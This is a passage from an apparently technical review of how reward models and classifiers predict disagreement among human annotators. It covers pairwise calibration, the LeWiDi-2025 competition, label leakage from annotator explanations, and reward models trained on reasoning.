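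This training reduced the average squared error of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, from 0.116 to 0.076. The first figure is based on the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdicts before training. Li and colleagues also divided the original model's outputs by a single fitted temperature, which made all its predictions less extreme and reduced the error to 0.084. This adjustment alone achieved about four fifths of the improvement, without teaching the model anything new about which pairs divide people.

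The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a series of randomly chosen personas. Personas can understate real disagreement, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a distribution of votes, but not that it can learn the distribution among people. It also hints that an annotation budget may be better spent on more pairs than on more votes per pair. Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave an error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, although the two versions also used different training methods.

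### What four votes can show

Testing calibration requires an estimate of the true share, and a handful of votes gives a poor one. If 70% of all potential annotators prefer A, four of them can never split 70/30. They will choose A unanimously 24% of the time and tie 26% of the time. The variance of the observed share is

p*(1 − p*)/n = 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 ≈ 0.05

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* includes a proof that the expected measured error is the true error plus this variance, averaged over the pairs. For the 70/30 pair, that gives:

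| Predicted share for A | True error | Expected error with four votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.053 |
| 67% (three models, split two to one) | 0.001 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.143 |

The noise adds the same amount to every prediction's expected error, so with enough pairs the best model still scores best. But the score is hard to interpret by itself, since even a perfect model appears to have an error of 0.053. With ten votes the noise falls to 0.021, and with 100 votes, roughly what DICES has, it falls to 0.002. A researcher can estimate the noise and subtract it. If s is the observed share from n votes, the estimate s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is correct on average, provided that each pair has at least two votes.

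Absolute differences work less well because they can favor a model that ignores the minority completely. Suppose a test has one vote per pair, and 70% of people prefer A. The expected absolute error of a predicted share p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1, a prediction that everyone prefers A. The Manhattan and Wasserstein distances have the same problem, since both amount to absolute differences when there are only two answers.

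### Same shares, different dissenters

The main limit of pairwise calibration is that, even with unlimited votes, it can't show whether the same people dissent each time. Suppose two populations of 100 people each judge ten pairs, and every pair splits 70/30. In the first population, the same 30 people dissent every time. In the second, the dissenters change from pair to pair, and each person dissents on exactly three of the ten.

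| | Same 30 people dissent | Everyone dissents on three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on every pair | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Calibration error of an ensemble that predicts 70/30 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer for the best-served person | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer for the worst-served person | 0% | 70% |

An ensemble could match both populations with two reward models, one that always sides with the majority (weighted 0.7) and one that always opposes it (weighted 0.3). The second model matches the preferences of 30 people in the first population, and a chatbot trained on it might suit them, but neither model matches the preferences of anyone in the second population.

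The researchers acknowledge this problem, known as non-identifiability. Because infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same shares, the researchers aim for any calibrated ensemble and don't claim to recover real groups. Distinguishing the two populations would require linking each person's votes across pairs, which the method can't do because it deliberately doesn't use annotator identities.

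Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, even on a single pair of answers, an anonymous 50/50 vote is compatible with three situations. Annotators may be split into two camps with settled views, they may all waver and choose differently from one day to the next, or they may have no preference but be required to pick an answer. Personalised models could help in the first situation, but they would be fitting noise in the other two.

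To separate all three situations, a researcher needs to let annotators say they have no preference and to ask the same people again. The repeated answers let the researcher compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. On a 70/30 pair, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time. If everyone has a settled view, nobody changes their answer, so the gap between the two rates is 42 percentage points. If everyone instead has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, people also contradict themselves 42% of the time, and the gap is zero.

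The calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Annotators who remember what they chose may repeat it for consistency, which would make a passing preference look settled. A long wait, like the month in *VariErr NLI*, should reduce this problem. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Asking annotators again also wouldn't distinguish the two populations in the table, because everyone in both could have settled views about every pair.

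### What ordinary models do with contested pairs

Most reward models aren't trained to be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the pooled helpfulness score of each answer, from 1 to 5, and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them considered the answers tied. It was 1.22 when annotators disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Opposing opinions should largely cancel out in a pooled score, so the model should have predicted small gaps for these pairs.

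Bradley-Terry models had a similar problem. On the MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed about, a model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred, and one trained on every vote gave it 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on every vote thus made the model less confident in general, not specifically where people disagree, which fits the earlier finding that it was no better at picking out the disputed pairs. Two much larger reward models from 2024, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on that test, so neither did better than guessing.

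The model by Zhang and colleagues that gives each answer a range of scores reached 0.615. It trains on whether each annotator's preference was strong, slight or a tie, while an earlier version from *Distributional Preference Learning* uses only which answer won. The earlier version scored 0.549 and predicted only 53.3% of annotators' choices, so the more detailed labels may account for part of the improvement.

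Language models used as judges were as decisive as the reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73.1% of those they agreed about. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request that others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the judge from penalising cautious chatbots, but it would also remove the prompts that are most useful for testing whether a judge represents minority views.

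*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines how confident models are on contested items, using the 20,148 social media posts in HateXplain. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, and measured accuracy against the majority label. The third version has a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averages those outputs. The last column covers posts where annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and the model chose wrongly.

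| Training data | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator's own labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The researchers conclude that none of these methods can recover what majority voting discards. The models' low accuracy on split posts is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the wider population splits 60/40 between two labels and three annotators vote 2–1, the winning label is the population's favourite only 60% of the time, so a model that always predicted the favourite would score 60%. The three models scored 59.5%, 60.5% and 55.3% on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", which may be close to the best possible accuracy for labels based on three votes.

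The difference in confidence is more informative. A model that is right about 60% of the time shouldn't assign 71% confidence to its wrong predictions, and training on individual labels reduced this overconfidence. But the model's prediction still matched a minority label on only 30.7% of split posts, barely more than the 29.1% after training on majority labels. Averaging the 106 outputs may have hidden minority views that some of them captured.

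The HateXplain annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had about as much overlap in their highlights as those who agreed, with averages of 0.586 and 0.568 respectively, where 1 means identical highlights. The researchers take this as evidence that the annotators read the posts properly but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Highlights alone therefore don't explain the disagreement. A sentence saying why a word does or doesn't make a post hateful might explain more.

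### Calibration against a majority label

A model is usually called calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this standard is misleading if "right" means agreeing with the majority. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

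If annotators split 70/30 on each of 100 pairs and a model correctly predicts 70% every time, the model always favors the majority's answer. Measured against the majority's choice, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 70%, so its calibration error is 0.30. A model that gives the majority's answer 100% on every pair has an error of zero. Tuning a model to reduce this error would therefore train it to ignore the minority.

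Baan and colleagues showed this problem on ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. They compared RoBERTa, another older language model, with a hypothetical predictor that outputs the exact human shares. The distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and human shares. This measure is reasonable here because, with 100 votes per pair, the human shares contain little noise.

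| Predictor | Expected calibration error | Average distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with a fitted temperature | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact human shares | 0.25 | 0 |

The perfect predictor scores worst of the three on the usual measure. Fitting a temperature almost eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but hardly brought its predictions closer to the human shares. It reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones. RoBERTa could have done much better, since predictions based on just 20 of the 100 votes were far closer to the shares among all 100.

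Checking confidence against individual votes instead of the majority label would fix part of the problem, because a model that predicts 70% on a 70/30 pair would then be right 70% of the time. But sorting predictions into bins can still hide large errors. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first answer on half of the pairs, and 50% prefer it on the other half. A model that predicts 70% for the first answer on every pair matches 70% of the votes overall, so it appears perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 20 points on every pair. Pairwise calibration would expose the error because it compares the predicted and actual shares on each pair.

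## LeWiDi-2025: predicting individual annotators, with and without their explanations

Data that link each vote to a person can show whether a model that matches the share of votes for each label also predicts who dissents. The LeWiDi-2025 (Learning with Disagreements) competition used such data to test both abilities. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams submitted predictions. In Task A they predicted the distribution of labels on each item, and in Task B they predicted the label that each annotator gave. The minority here is an individual whose label differs from the other annotators' labels on the same item.

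None of the four datasets contains preferences between AI answers.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply on social media is ironic | 18,778 | 506 | No |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | No |
| Par | How closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Yes |
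| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither | 500 | 4 | Yes |

The results therefore show how well a method can predict someone's judgements from their earlier ones, but not how well it would predict which chatbot answer that person prefers. For VariErr NLI, the organisers used the labels from the first round, before the annotators reviewed one another's reasons, so the systems also had to predict labels that turned out to be mistakes.

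### One item, two tests

For ratings on a scale, Task A uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps the predicted ratings would have to move to reproduce the real distribution by the shortest route. Task B uses the normalised absolute distance:

average over annotators of |predicted rating − actual rating| / range of the scale

One Par item compares "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators, A1 to A4, rated the pair −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the soft label puts 25% on each of those ratings. The scale runs from −5 to 5, a range of 10. Three hypothetical systems would score as follows.

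| Predictions for A1, A2, A3 and A4 | Wasserstein distance (Task A) | Normalised absolute distance (Task B) |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 0.325 |
| 5, 4, −1, −3 | 0 | 0.65 |

The system in the last row predicts the distribution perfectly but assigns every rating to the wrong person. If a system computes its distribution from one predicted rating per person, it can't get every person right and the distribution wrong. Its Wasserstein distance is never larger than its average absolute error on individuals, because changing each person's predicted rating to their actual one is one way to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one.

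For yes-or-no labels, Task A uses the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. Task B uses the error rate, which is the proportion of annotators whose label the system got wrong. Suppose three of five annotators call a reply ironic and a system predicts that all five do. The Manhattan distance is |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8, and the error rate is 0.4.

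VariErr NLI lets an annotator choose more than one label, so the organisers scored "true", "false" and "neither" as three separate yes-or-no questions and averaged the results. On one item, two annotators chose "true" and two chose "neither". A system that predicts "true" for everyone is wrong about the same two annotators on "true" and "neither", and right about everyone on "false". Its error rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, although it mispredicted half of the annotators. Error rates on VariErr NLI therefore understate the share of annotators a system mispredicts.

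Task B evaluates predictions for individual annotators, but its score doesn't separate errors on dissenters from errors on everyone else. In the irony example, a system that mispredicts the two dissenters has the same error rate as one that mispredicts two of the three people in the majority.

### The leading systems

Opt-ICL, the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), won both tasks overall. It fills a prompt with an annotator's earlier ratings, adds the new item, and takes the probability that a language model, Gemma 3 12B, gives to each possible label. The prompt holds 16 to 35 earlier ratings on average, depending on the dataset. Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets, many with varied human answers, then on the competition's data. To predict the shares, they combined the predictions for individual annotators.

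Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a simpler version of the same idea. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ten of the annotator's earlier labels and did no training. Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, came third overall but first on Par and VariErr NLI. They trained much smaller models that combine the text with details about the annotator, such as age and gender.

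Lower scores are better throughout. The last column shows a baseline that always predicts the average distribution in the training data (Task A) or each annotator's most frequent label (Task B).

| Dataset and test | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, shares | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Irony, individuals | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, shares | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
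| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Par, shares | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Par, individuals | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI, shares | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| VariErr NLI, individuals | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The same four teams took the top four places in both tasks, in the same order. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding individual annotators improves predictions in general. But some of the agreement is to be expected, because all three leading systems calculated their shares from their predictions for individuals.

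On the irony data, a system could predict the shares well but individual annotators poorly. Seven systems beat the baseline on the shares, but only Opt-ICL did significantly better on individuals, by less than three percentage points. Another team, BoN Appetit, beat the baseline on the shares (0.466), but its error rate on individuals was far worse (0.414 against the baseline's 0.316), which a developer who looked only at the shares would have missed.

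A system can also score better on these measures by somewhat underweighting unlikely answers, because the measures are absolute distances and most items have only four or five votes. Sorensen and Choi tried several ways of turning their probabilities into shares and submitted whichever scored best on the development data, a separate set of items for tuning. For sarcasm and VariErr NLI, the best method blended the full probabilities with the model's single best guess for each annotator. A best guess leaves out every label except the most probable one, so blending it in will usually shrink the predicted shares of less common labels.

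### Past ratings, demographics and value profiles

Opt-ICL depends heavily on the earlier ratings in its prompt. When Sorensen and Choi cut them to one, the normalised distance on Par rose from 0.119 to 0.216, even though the prompt still contained the annotator's ID and the model had trained on that person's ratings. Errors rose on the other datasets too. Leaving out demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the error rate rose from 0.289 to 0.295.

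This fits the earlier evidence that demographics add little once a model has someone's past ratings. The one partial exception was the McMaster team's fourth-place system, which used demographics but no examples of past ratings. The team found that nationality and ethnicity helped.

Value profiles are another way to use past ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues had a language model read some of a rater's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A profile might describe someone who tolerates crude jokes but objects to contempt for religion. Another model then predicted the person's other ratings from this description. Past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings, and grouping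 people by profile explained their differences better than the most predictive demographic grouping.

A model writes a value profile from a person's ratings, so the profile can't add any evidence about that person. Its advantage is that people can read it and correct it if it misdescribes them. An annotator's own explanation could add new evidence, because two people can give the same rating for different reasons.

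A model can also learn from past ratings how an annotator uses the scale, which improves the individual scores but has little to do with the annotator's views. On Par, one annotator gave a 0 to most question pairs that didn't contradict each other, including unrelated ones, where other annotators used negative numbers. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models reproduced this pattern, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

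The same models did less well on disagreements that depended on interpretation. They often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked straightforward but divided the annotators. In one example from the irony data, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" The question makes sense if taken literally, but more than half of the annotators considered it ironic.

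Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Which systems used the explanations

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently improved results on Par and VariErr NLI. All three leading teams used them, but the systems also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement.

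Opt-ICL's prompts include an explanation with each earlier rating. The model predicts the rating for a new item before any explanation of it, so that item's explanation can't influence the prediction. Sorensen and Choi did not test their system without explanations and leave studying their effect to future work. Nguyen and Dang report no trained model that ran without explanations on these datasets. Even their model without annotator information received all the annotators' explanations of an item, joined together.

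Of the three teams, only Ignatev and colleagues ran the same system with and without explanations. They tested three language models and two ways of choosing the ten past examples. Each score in the table is an average over those two ways, and the score without explanations comes before the arrow.

| Model | Par, individuals | VariErr NLI, individuals | Par, shares | VariErr NLI, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
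| GPT-4o | 0.135 → 0.125 | 0.255 → 0.235 | 1.21 → 1.15 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.155 → 0.140 | 0.265 → 0.245 | 1.53 → 1.36 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.145 → 0.140 | 0.230 → 0.250 | 1.40 → 1.37 | 0.40 → 0.45 |

On Par, the average scores improved slightly for every model. On VariErr NLI, explanations helped GPT-4o on both tests, helped Haiku only in predicting individuals, and made Llama worse on both. Ignatev and colleagues describe explanations as improving performance, especially on the shares, but on VariErr NLI that description fits only GPT-4o.

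These differences are also small for the VariErr NLI test set, which has 50 items and 199 labels. A wrong single label counts as two errors out of three, so an improvement of 0.02 corresponds to about six labels. The organisers' significance test treated scores of 0.233 and 0.308 on the VariErr NLI shares as a tie, which illustrates how noisy such small sets are. The higher score came from *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025), which used explanations written by a language model rather than by annotators.

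Ignatev and colleagues did not report results for dissenting labels separately. The gains on Par could therefore come from predicting dissenters better, predicting everyone else better, or learning how each person uses the scale.

### When the explanation gives away the label

Nguyen and Dang instead attached an annotator's explanation of an item to that item's text and trained the model to predict the annotator's label from both. If they also did this on the test items, the model had access to a statement of the judgement it was supposed to predict, a problem known as label leakage.

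Explanations on these datasets often make the label obvious. One VariErr NLI item pairs a text attributing rising productivity to investment in information technology with a claim attributing it to investment in the financial sector. An explanation that the cause was information technology and "not investment in financial sector" points to "false". Another explanation begins "We don't know whether", which points to "neither", and a model could learn to recognise that phrase without reading the two sentences. The number of explanations is also a clue, because annotators wrote one for each label they chose.

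The evidence that leakage affected the competition is strong but circumstantial. Nguyen and Dang describe only one input format and don't mention removing explanations at test time. Leonardelli and colleagues say that participants received the test data without labels, but they don't say whether it included explanations.

The scores fit what leakage would produce. On the irony and sarcasm datasets, which had no explanations, twinhter predicted individuals about as well as the baseline. On VariErr NLI its error rate was 0.124, less than half of Opt-ICL's. Nguyen and Dang attribute this low error rate to the small, fixed group of annotators and the extra information in the explanations. A small group does make individuals easier to learn, but Opt-ICL predicted the same four annotators with a far larger language model.

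Nguyen and Dang's simplest comparison supports the same conclusion. They trained a random forest, an older method, on the same text with explanations attached, using only word frequencies and annotator details. Its error rate on VariErr NLI was 0.24, slightly better than Opt-ICL's 0.270. Although word frequencies are a poor guide to whether one sentence implies another, they can easily show whether an explanation contains "we don't know". On Par, however, the random forest barely beat the baseline on individuals (0.34 against 0.36), so explanations may be harder to convert into an exact rating on an 11-point scale.

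Leakage would be especially misleading in research on minority views. An item's text usually gives some indication of the majority's label, so the explanation helps a model most when the annotator dissents. A leaky test would show high accuracy on the dissent subset, and a researcher might conclude that written reasons had taught the model to understand dissenters. In practice, a preference model has to predict a choice before the person makes it, when there is no explanation to read.

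Researchers can avoid leaking the labels by using only explanations that would exist at the time of the prediction. A person's explanations of earlier items are safe, and so are other people's explanations of the current item if the goal is to predict someone who hasn't labeled it yet. A researcher who suspects a leak can train a model on the explanations alone. If the model predicts the labels well, the explanations reveal them.

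### Learning to write the explanations

A model can also learn from explanations by being trained to produce them, so it needs none as input at test time. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) tried this on VariErr NLI with a classifier that predicts each annotator's labels and an explainer that writes the reason the annotator might give.

The classifier uses DeBERTa, a language model that turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. It adds an embedding for the annotator and another list representing their demographics, then predicts which labels they chose. The explainer, based on the text-generating model Flan-T5, has two versions. The "post-hoc" version receives the classifier's predicted probabilities in a written prompt. The "prefixed bridge" version receives the classifier's internal numbers, which a small network translates into a form Flan-T5 can use.

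The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. A label's F1 is high only if the model finds most of the cases where annotators chose that label and rarely predicts it elsewhere.

| System | Macro-F1 | Label sets predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier, no explanations | 70.5 | not reported |
| Post-hoc explainer | 92.3 | 92.2% |
| Prefixed bridge explainer | 93.9 | 92.4% |

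*Fine-Grained Perspectives* attributes the gain of more than 20 points to modelling the explanations, but the training procedure makes that doubtful. In the bridge version, the researchers froze the classifier before they trained the explainer, so the explanations could not change the classifier's predictions. In the post-hoc version, the two parts are not connected during training. If the reported labels come from the classifier, a DeBERTa classifier with no explainer should do equally well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

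The 70.5 comes instead from *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025), an entry in the competition. That system summarised the text with a smaller language model, without further training, whereas the 2026 classifier uses DeBERTa and has a different design. Either change could have improved the predictions.

The 70.5 may not be a valid F1 score. The 2025 paper compares five versions of the system and gives four of them an F1 of 70.5 on VariErr NLI and the other 69.5. Another table in the paper lists error rates on the development data of 0.705 for the same four and 0.695 for the other. The two tables are probably not both right, since a high F1 is good and a high error rate is bad. On the official test, all five versions had an error rate of 0.350, no better than the 0.345 from always predicting the most frequent label.

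The new scores are also surprisingly high. If a system predicts 92.4% of label sets exactly, its error rate is at most about 0.08, even if it gets every part of the remaining sets wrong. The competition's winner on this dataset scored 0.124, probably with the help of leaked explanations. The annotators' later review also ruled out 129 distinct labels, so at least 129 of the 1,933 labels they originally gave, or nearly 7%, were slips. A system that couldn't anticipate slips would have to predict almost everything else perfectly to reach 92%. Someone should reproduce the result before relying on it.

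*Fine-Grained Perspectives* reports results for each of the four annotators but not for dissenting labels. Macro-F1 ranged from 87.9 to 96.7 with the post-hoc explainer and from 92.0 to 95.5 with the bridge. Each annotator gave only about 50 labels in the test set, so a five-point difference in exact matches is two or three cases. The paper therefore treats the differences between annotators as descriptive and does no significance tests.

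A sound test of the idea would train the classifier and explainer together, so that errors in the explanations also update the classifier. It would also need the usual controls, one without explanations and one with explanations shuffled between annotators, scored on the dissent subset.

### What four annotators can show

The four VariErr NLI annotators were three Chinese master's students aged 22 to 25 and a German postdoctoral researcher aged 33. Any difference between the German annotator and the others could be due to nationality, education, age or personal habit, so we can't tell from these four people how well a model represents Germans or older annotators.

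Four people are also too few to reveal small minorities. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random group of four would include someone who holds it only 19% of the time.

Each annotator labelled nearly all the items, so the data can show whether a model learns a particular person's judgements. But 50 test items are too few even for that. If a fifth of the 199 labels in the VariErr NLI test set were dissents, accuracy on those 40 labels would have a standard error of about eight points, and a ten-point gain from written reasons would mean only four more correct labels.

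The irony and sarcasm datasets have hundreds of annotators, enough to study people who often dissent, but they include no explanations. None of the four datasets has both many annotators and written explanations.

Researchers could still learn more from VariErr NLI, because its items come from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each one. A talk at the Lamarr Institute (2025) combined the two datasets to study whether a few labels with explanations can approximate the judgements of a large crowd. The same combination could produce a better dissent subset, made up of labels that one of the four annotators chose and later stood by but few of the 100 people chose. The later review would remove many of the mistakes, and the larger crowd would show which labels were really uncommon. Testing on all 500 items in rotation, with each held out of training once, would give about ten times as many test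 labels as the competition had.

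## Reasoning written by models and its effect on predicting disagreement

Few annotators write down their reasons, so developers often have a language model write them instead. Model-written reasoning costs little to produce, and reward models that produce it have done well on benchmarks with only one correct verdict per pair. Testing whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement requires comparing its predictions with how people's votes split. Most such tests define the minority as whoever was outvoted on a single item.

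### Reward models that learn from reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed a language model pairs of answers, told it which answer had won and asked it to explain why. They then trained chatbots on the choices and the explanations together. Their starting point was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They added a second term to its loss:

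loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) − γ log P(explanation, given the prompt and the choice)

The setting γ controls how much the explanations count. The explanations raised the chatbot's win rate against its starting version by 8–9%, and on one dataset it matched DPO with 3,000 training pairs instead of 9,000. The content of the explanations mattered, because a chatbot trained on explanations from the wrong pairs lost 99% of its comparisons with one trained on the right ones. However, GPT-4o was the judge, so these results don't show whether the chatbot satisfied more people, let alone people with unusual tastes. The explanations also defended only the recorded choice, so if that choice is a majority label, no explanation supports the outvoted answer.

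Other developers trained the judge itself to write reasoning before its verdict. Prometheus and Auto-J, both published in 2024, were early examples, and RM-R1 (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 81.4% on two benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, against 67.8% for an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

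Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which annotators' written reasons served as the target for the model's reasoning. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences with free-text reasons, and had a language model split each text into separate points. Their reward model writes a list of reasons and then a verdict. Another language model checks which of the listed reasons match the annotator's, with each reason matched at most once. The training reward is

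reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

The verdict scores 1 if it agrees with the human label and 0 otherwise. The model's reasons score higher when the ones that match the annotator's come early in the list. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the model's first and third match two of them. The list is 1/1 correct at the first match and 2/3 correct at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

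| Model and training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasons and verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasons and verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on the verdict alone also made the model's reasoning less like the annotators'. The model recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%, whereas training on both raised the share to 37%. With verdict-only training, 62% of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%.

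These are substantial gains, but they don't show better prediction of people's preferences. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is usually right. During training, the two versions agreed with the human labels about equally often. Wang and colleagues also built a test set of creative writing, where tastes differ more, but they removed every example on which its three annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350.

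The reward also works against dissenters. A model whose reasons perfectly match those of an outvoted annotator gets no reward if those reasons lead it to a verdict that differs from the label. The verdict was included because a model rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

### Two ways to gain six points

Even a gain in predicting human labels could be majority-view fitting. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 60 of 100 pairs and split 70/30 on the other 40. A reward model that gives one verdict per pair initially agrees with the majority on 80% of both kinds. Two different improvements give it the same new score:

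| | Unanimous pairs | Split pairs | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy for dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Better on unanimous pairs | 90% | 80% | 86% | 20% |
| Better on split pairs | 80% | 95% | 86% | 5% |

A model's overall score can improve because it corrects mistakes that everyone would recognise, or because of a change that makes it wrong more often for dissenters. The score doesn't show which has happened. Reasoning could help dissenters only if the model used it to predict the share of votes or a particular person's choice.

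### Sixty ways to predict a split vote

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models to predict shares of annotators' votes. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. The emotion task had separate datasets for positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, making five datasets in all.

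Ni and colleagues compared models trained in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that people are likely to prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and the model typically learns to reason at length before answering. The researchers tested RLHF models with and without a request to reason before answering, and RLVR models with their usual long reasoning.

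They tested each of these three approaches with and without five examples and their vote shares in the prompt. They combined each of these versions with two ways of getting the predicted share. The model either stated it directly or predicted the most likely label ten times, in which case they used each label's frequency as its share. This gave twelve prompt settings, which they ran on models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

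If p is the real share of annotators who chose a label and p̂ the predicted share, the two main measures are

distance = average of |p̂ − p|

variance correlation = correlation between p̂(1 − p̂) and p(1 − p)

The variance p(1 − p) is largest when people split evenly, so the correlation measures whether a model can identify the items that divide people. It doesn't measure whether the model predicts the right majority, because a prediction of 80% has the same variance as a real share of 20%. Ni and colleagues therefore needed both measures. They used 1,000 random items per dataset and a separate set of 200 contested items, on which the minority had at least two votes and between a third and a half of the total. All items had at least four votes.

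Stating the share directly was closer to the human votes in 98% of comparisons on contested items, so the main results use that method. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first-named approach.

| Comparison | Distance, random items | Majority label, random items | Distance, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR against RLHF | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| RLHF with reasoning against RLHF without | 72% | 66% | 70% |

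Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement, while step-by-step prompting makes RLHF models better at it. When they asked for the most likely label instead of a share, the RLVR models predicted the majority label better in 62.5% of comparisons. We would expect models to do better on the majority label and worse on contested shares if they were fitting the majority view.

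To explain the difference, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech predictions on which two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (RLVR) and DeepSeek-V3 (RLHF), diverged most. R1's reasoning usually assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while V3's covered how people with different backgrounds might react. For example, one post accused technology companies of plotting to steal the 2018 election and called the left desperate. R1's reasoning was that the left is not a protected group, while V3's was that people on the left might take offence. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one correct answer encourages R1's approach. This is plausible, but they chose extreme cases and did not vary the training. They also made the RLVR models reason for longer, which did not significantly change results on contested items, so the amount of reasoning is probably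 not the problem.

### How much the 18% shows

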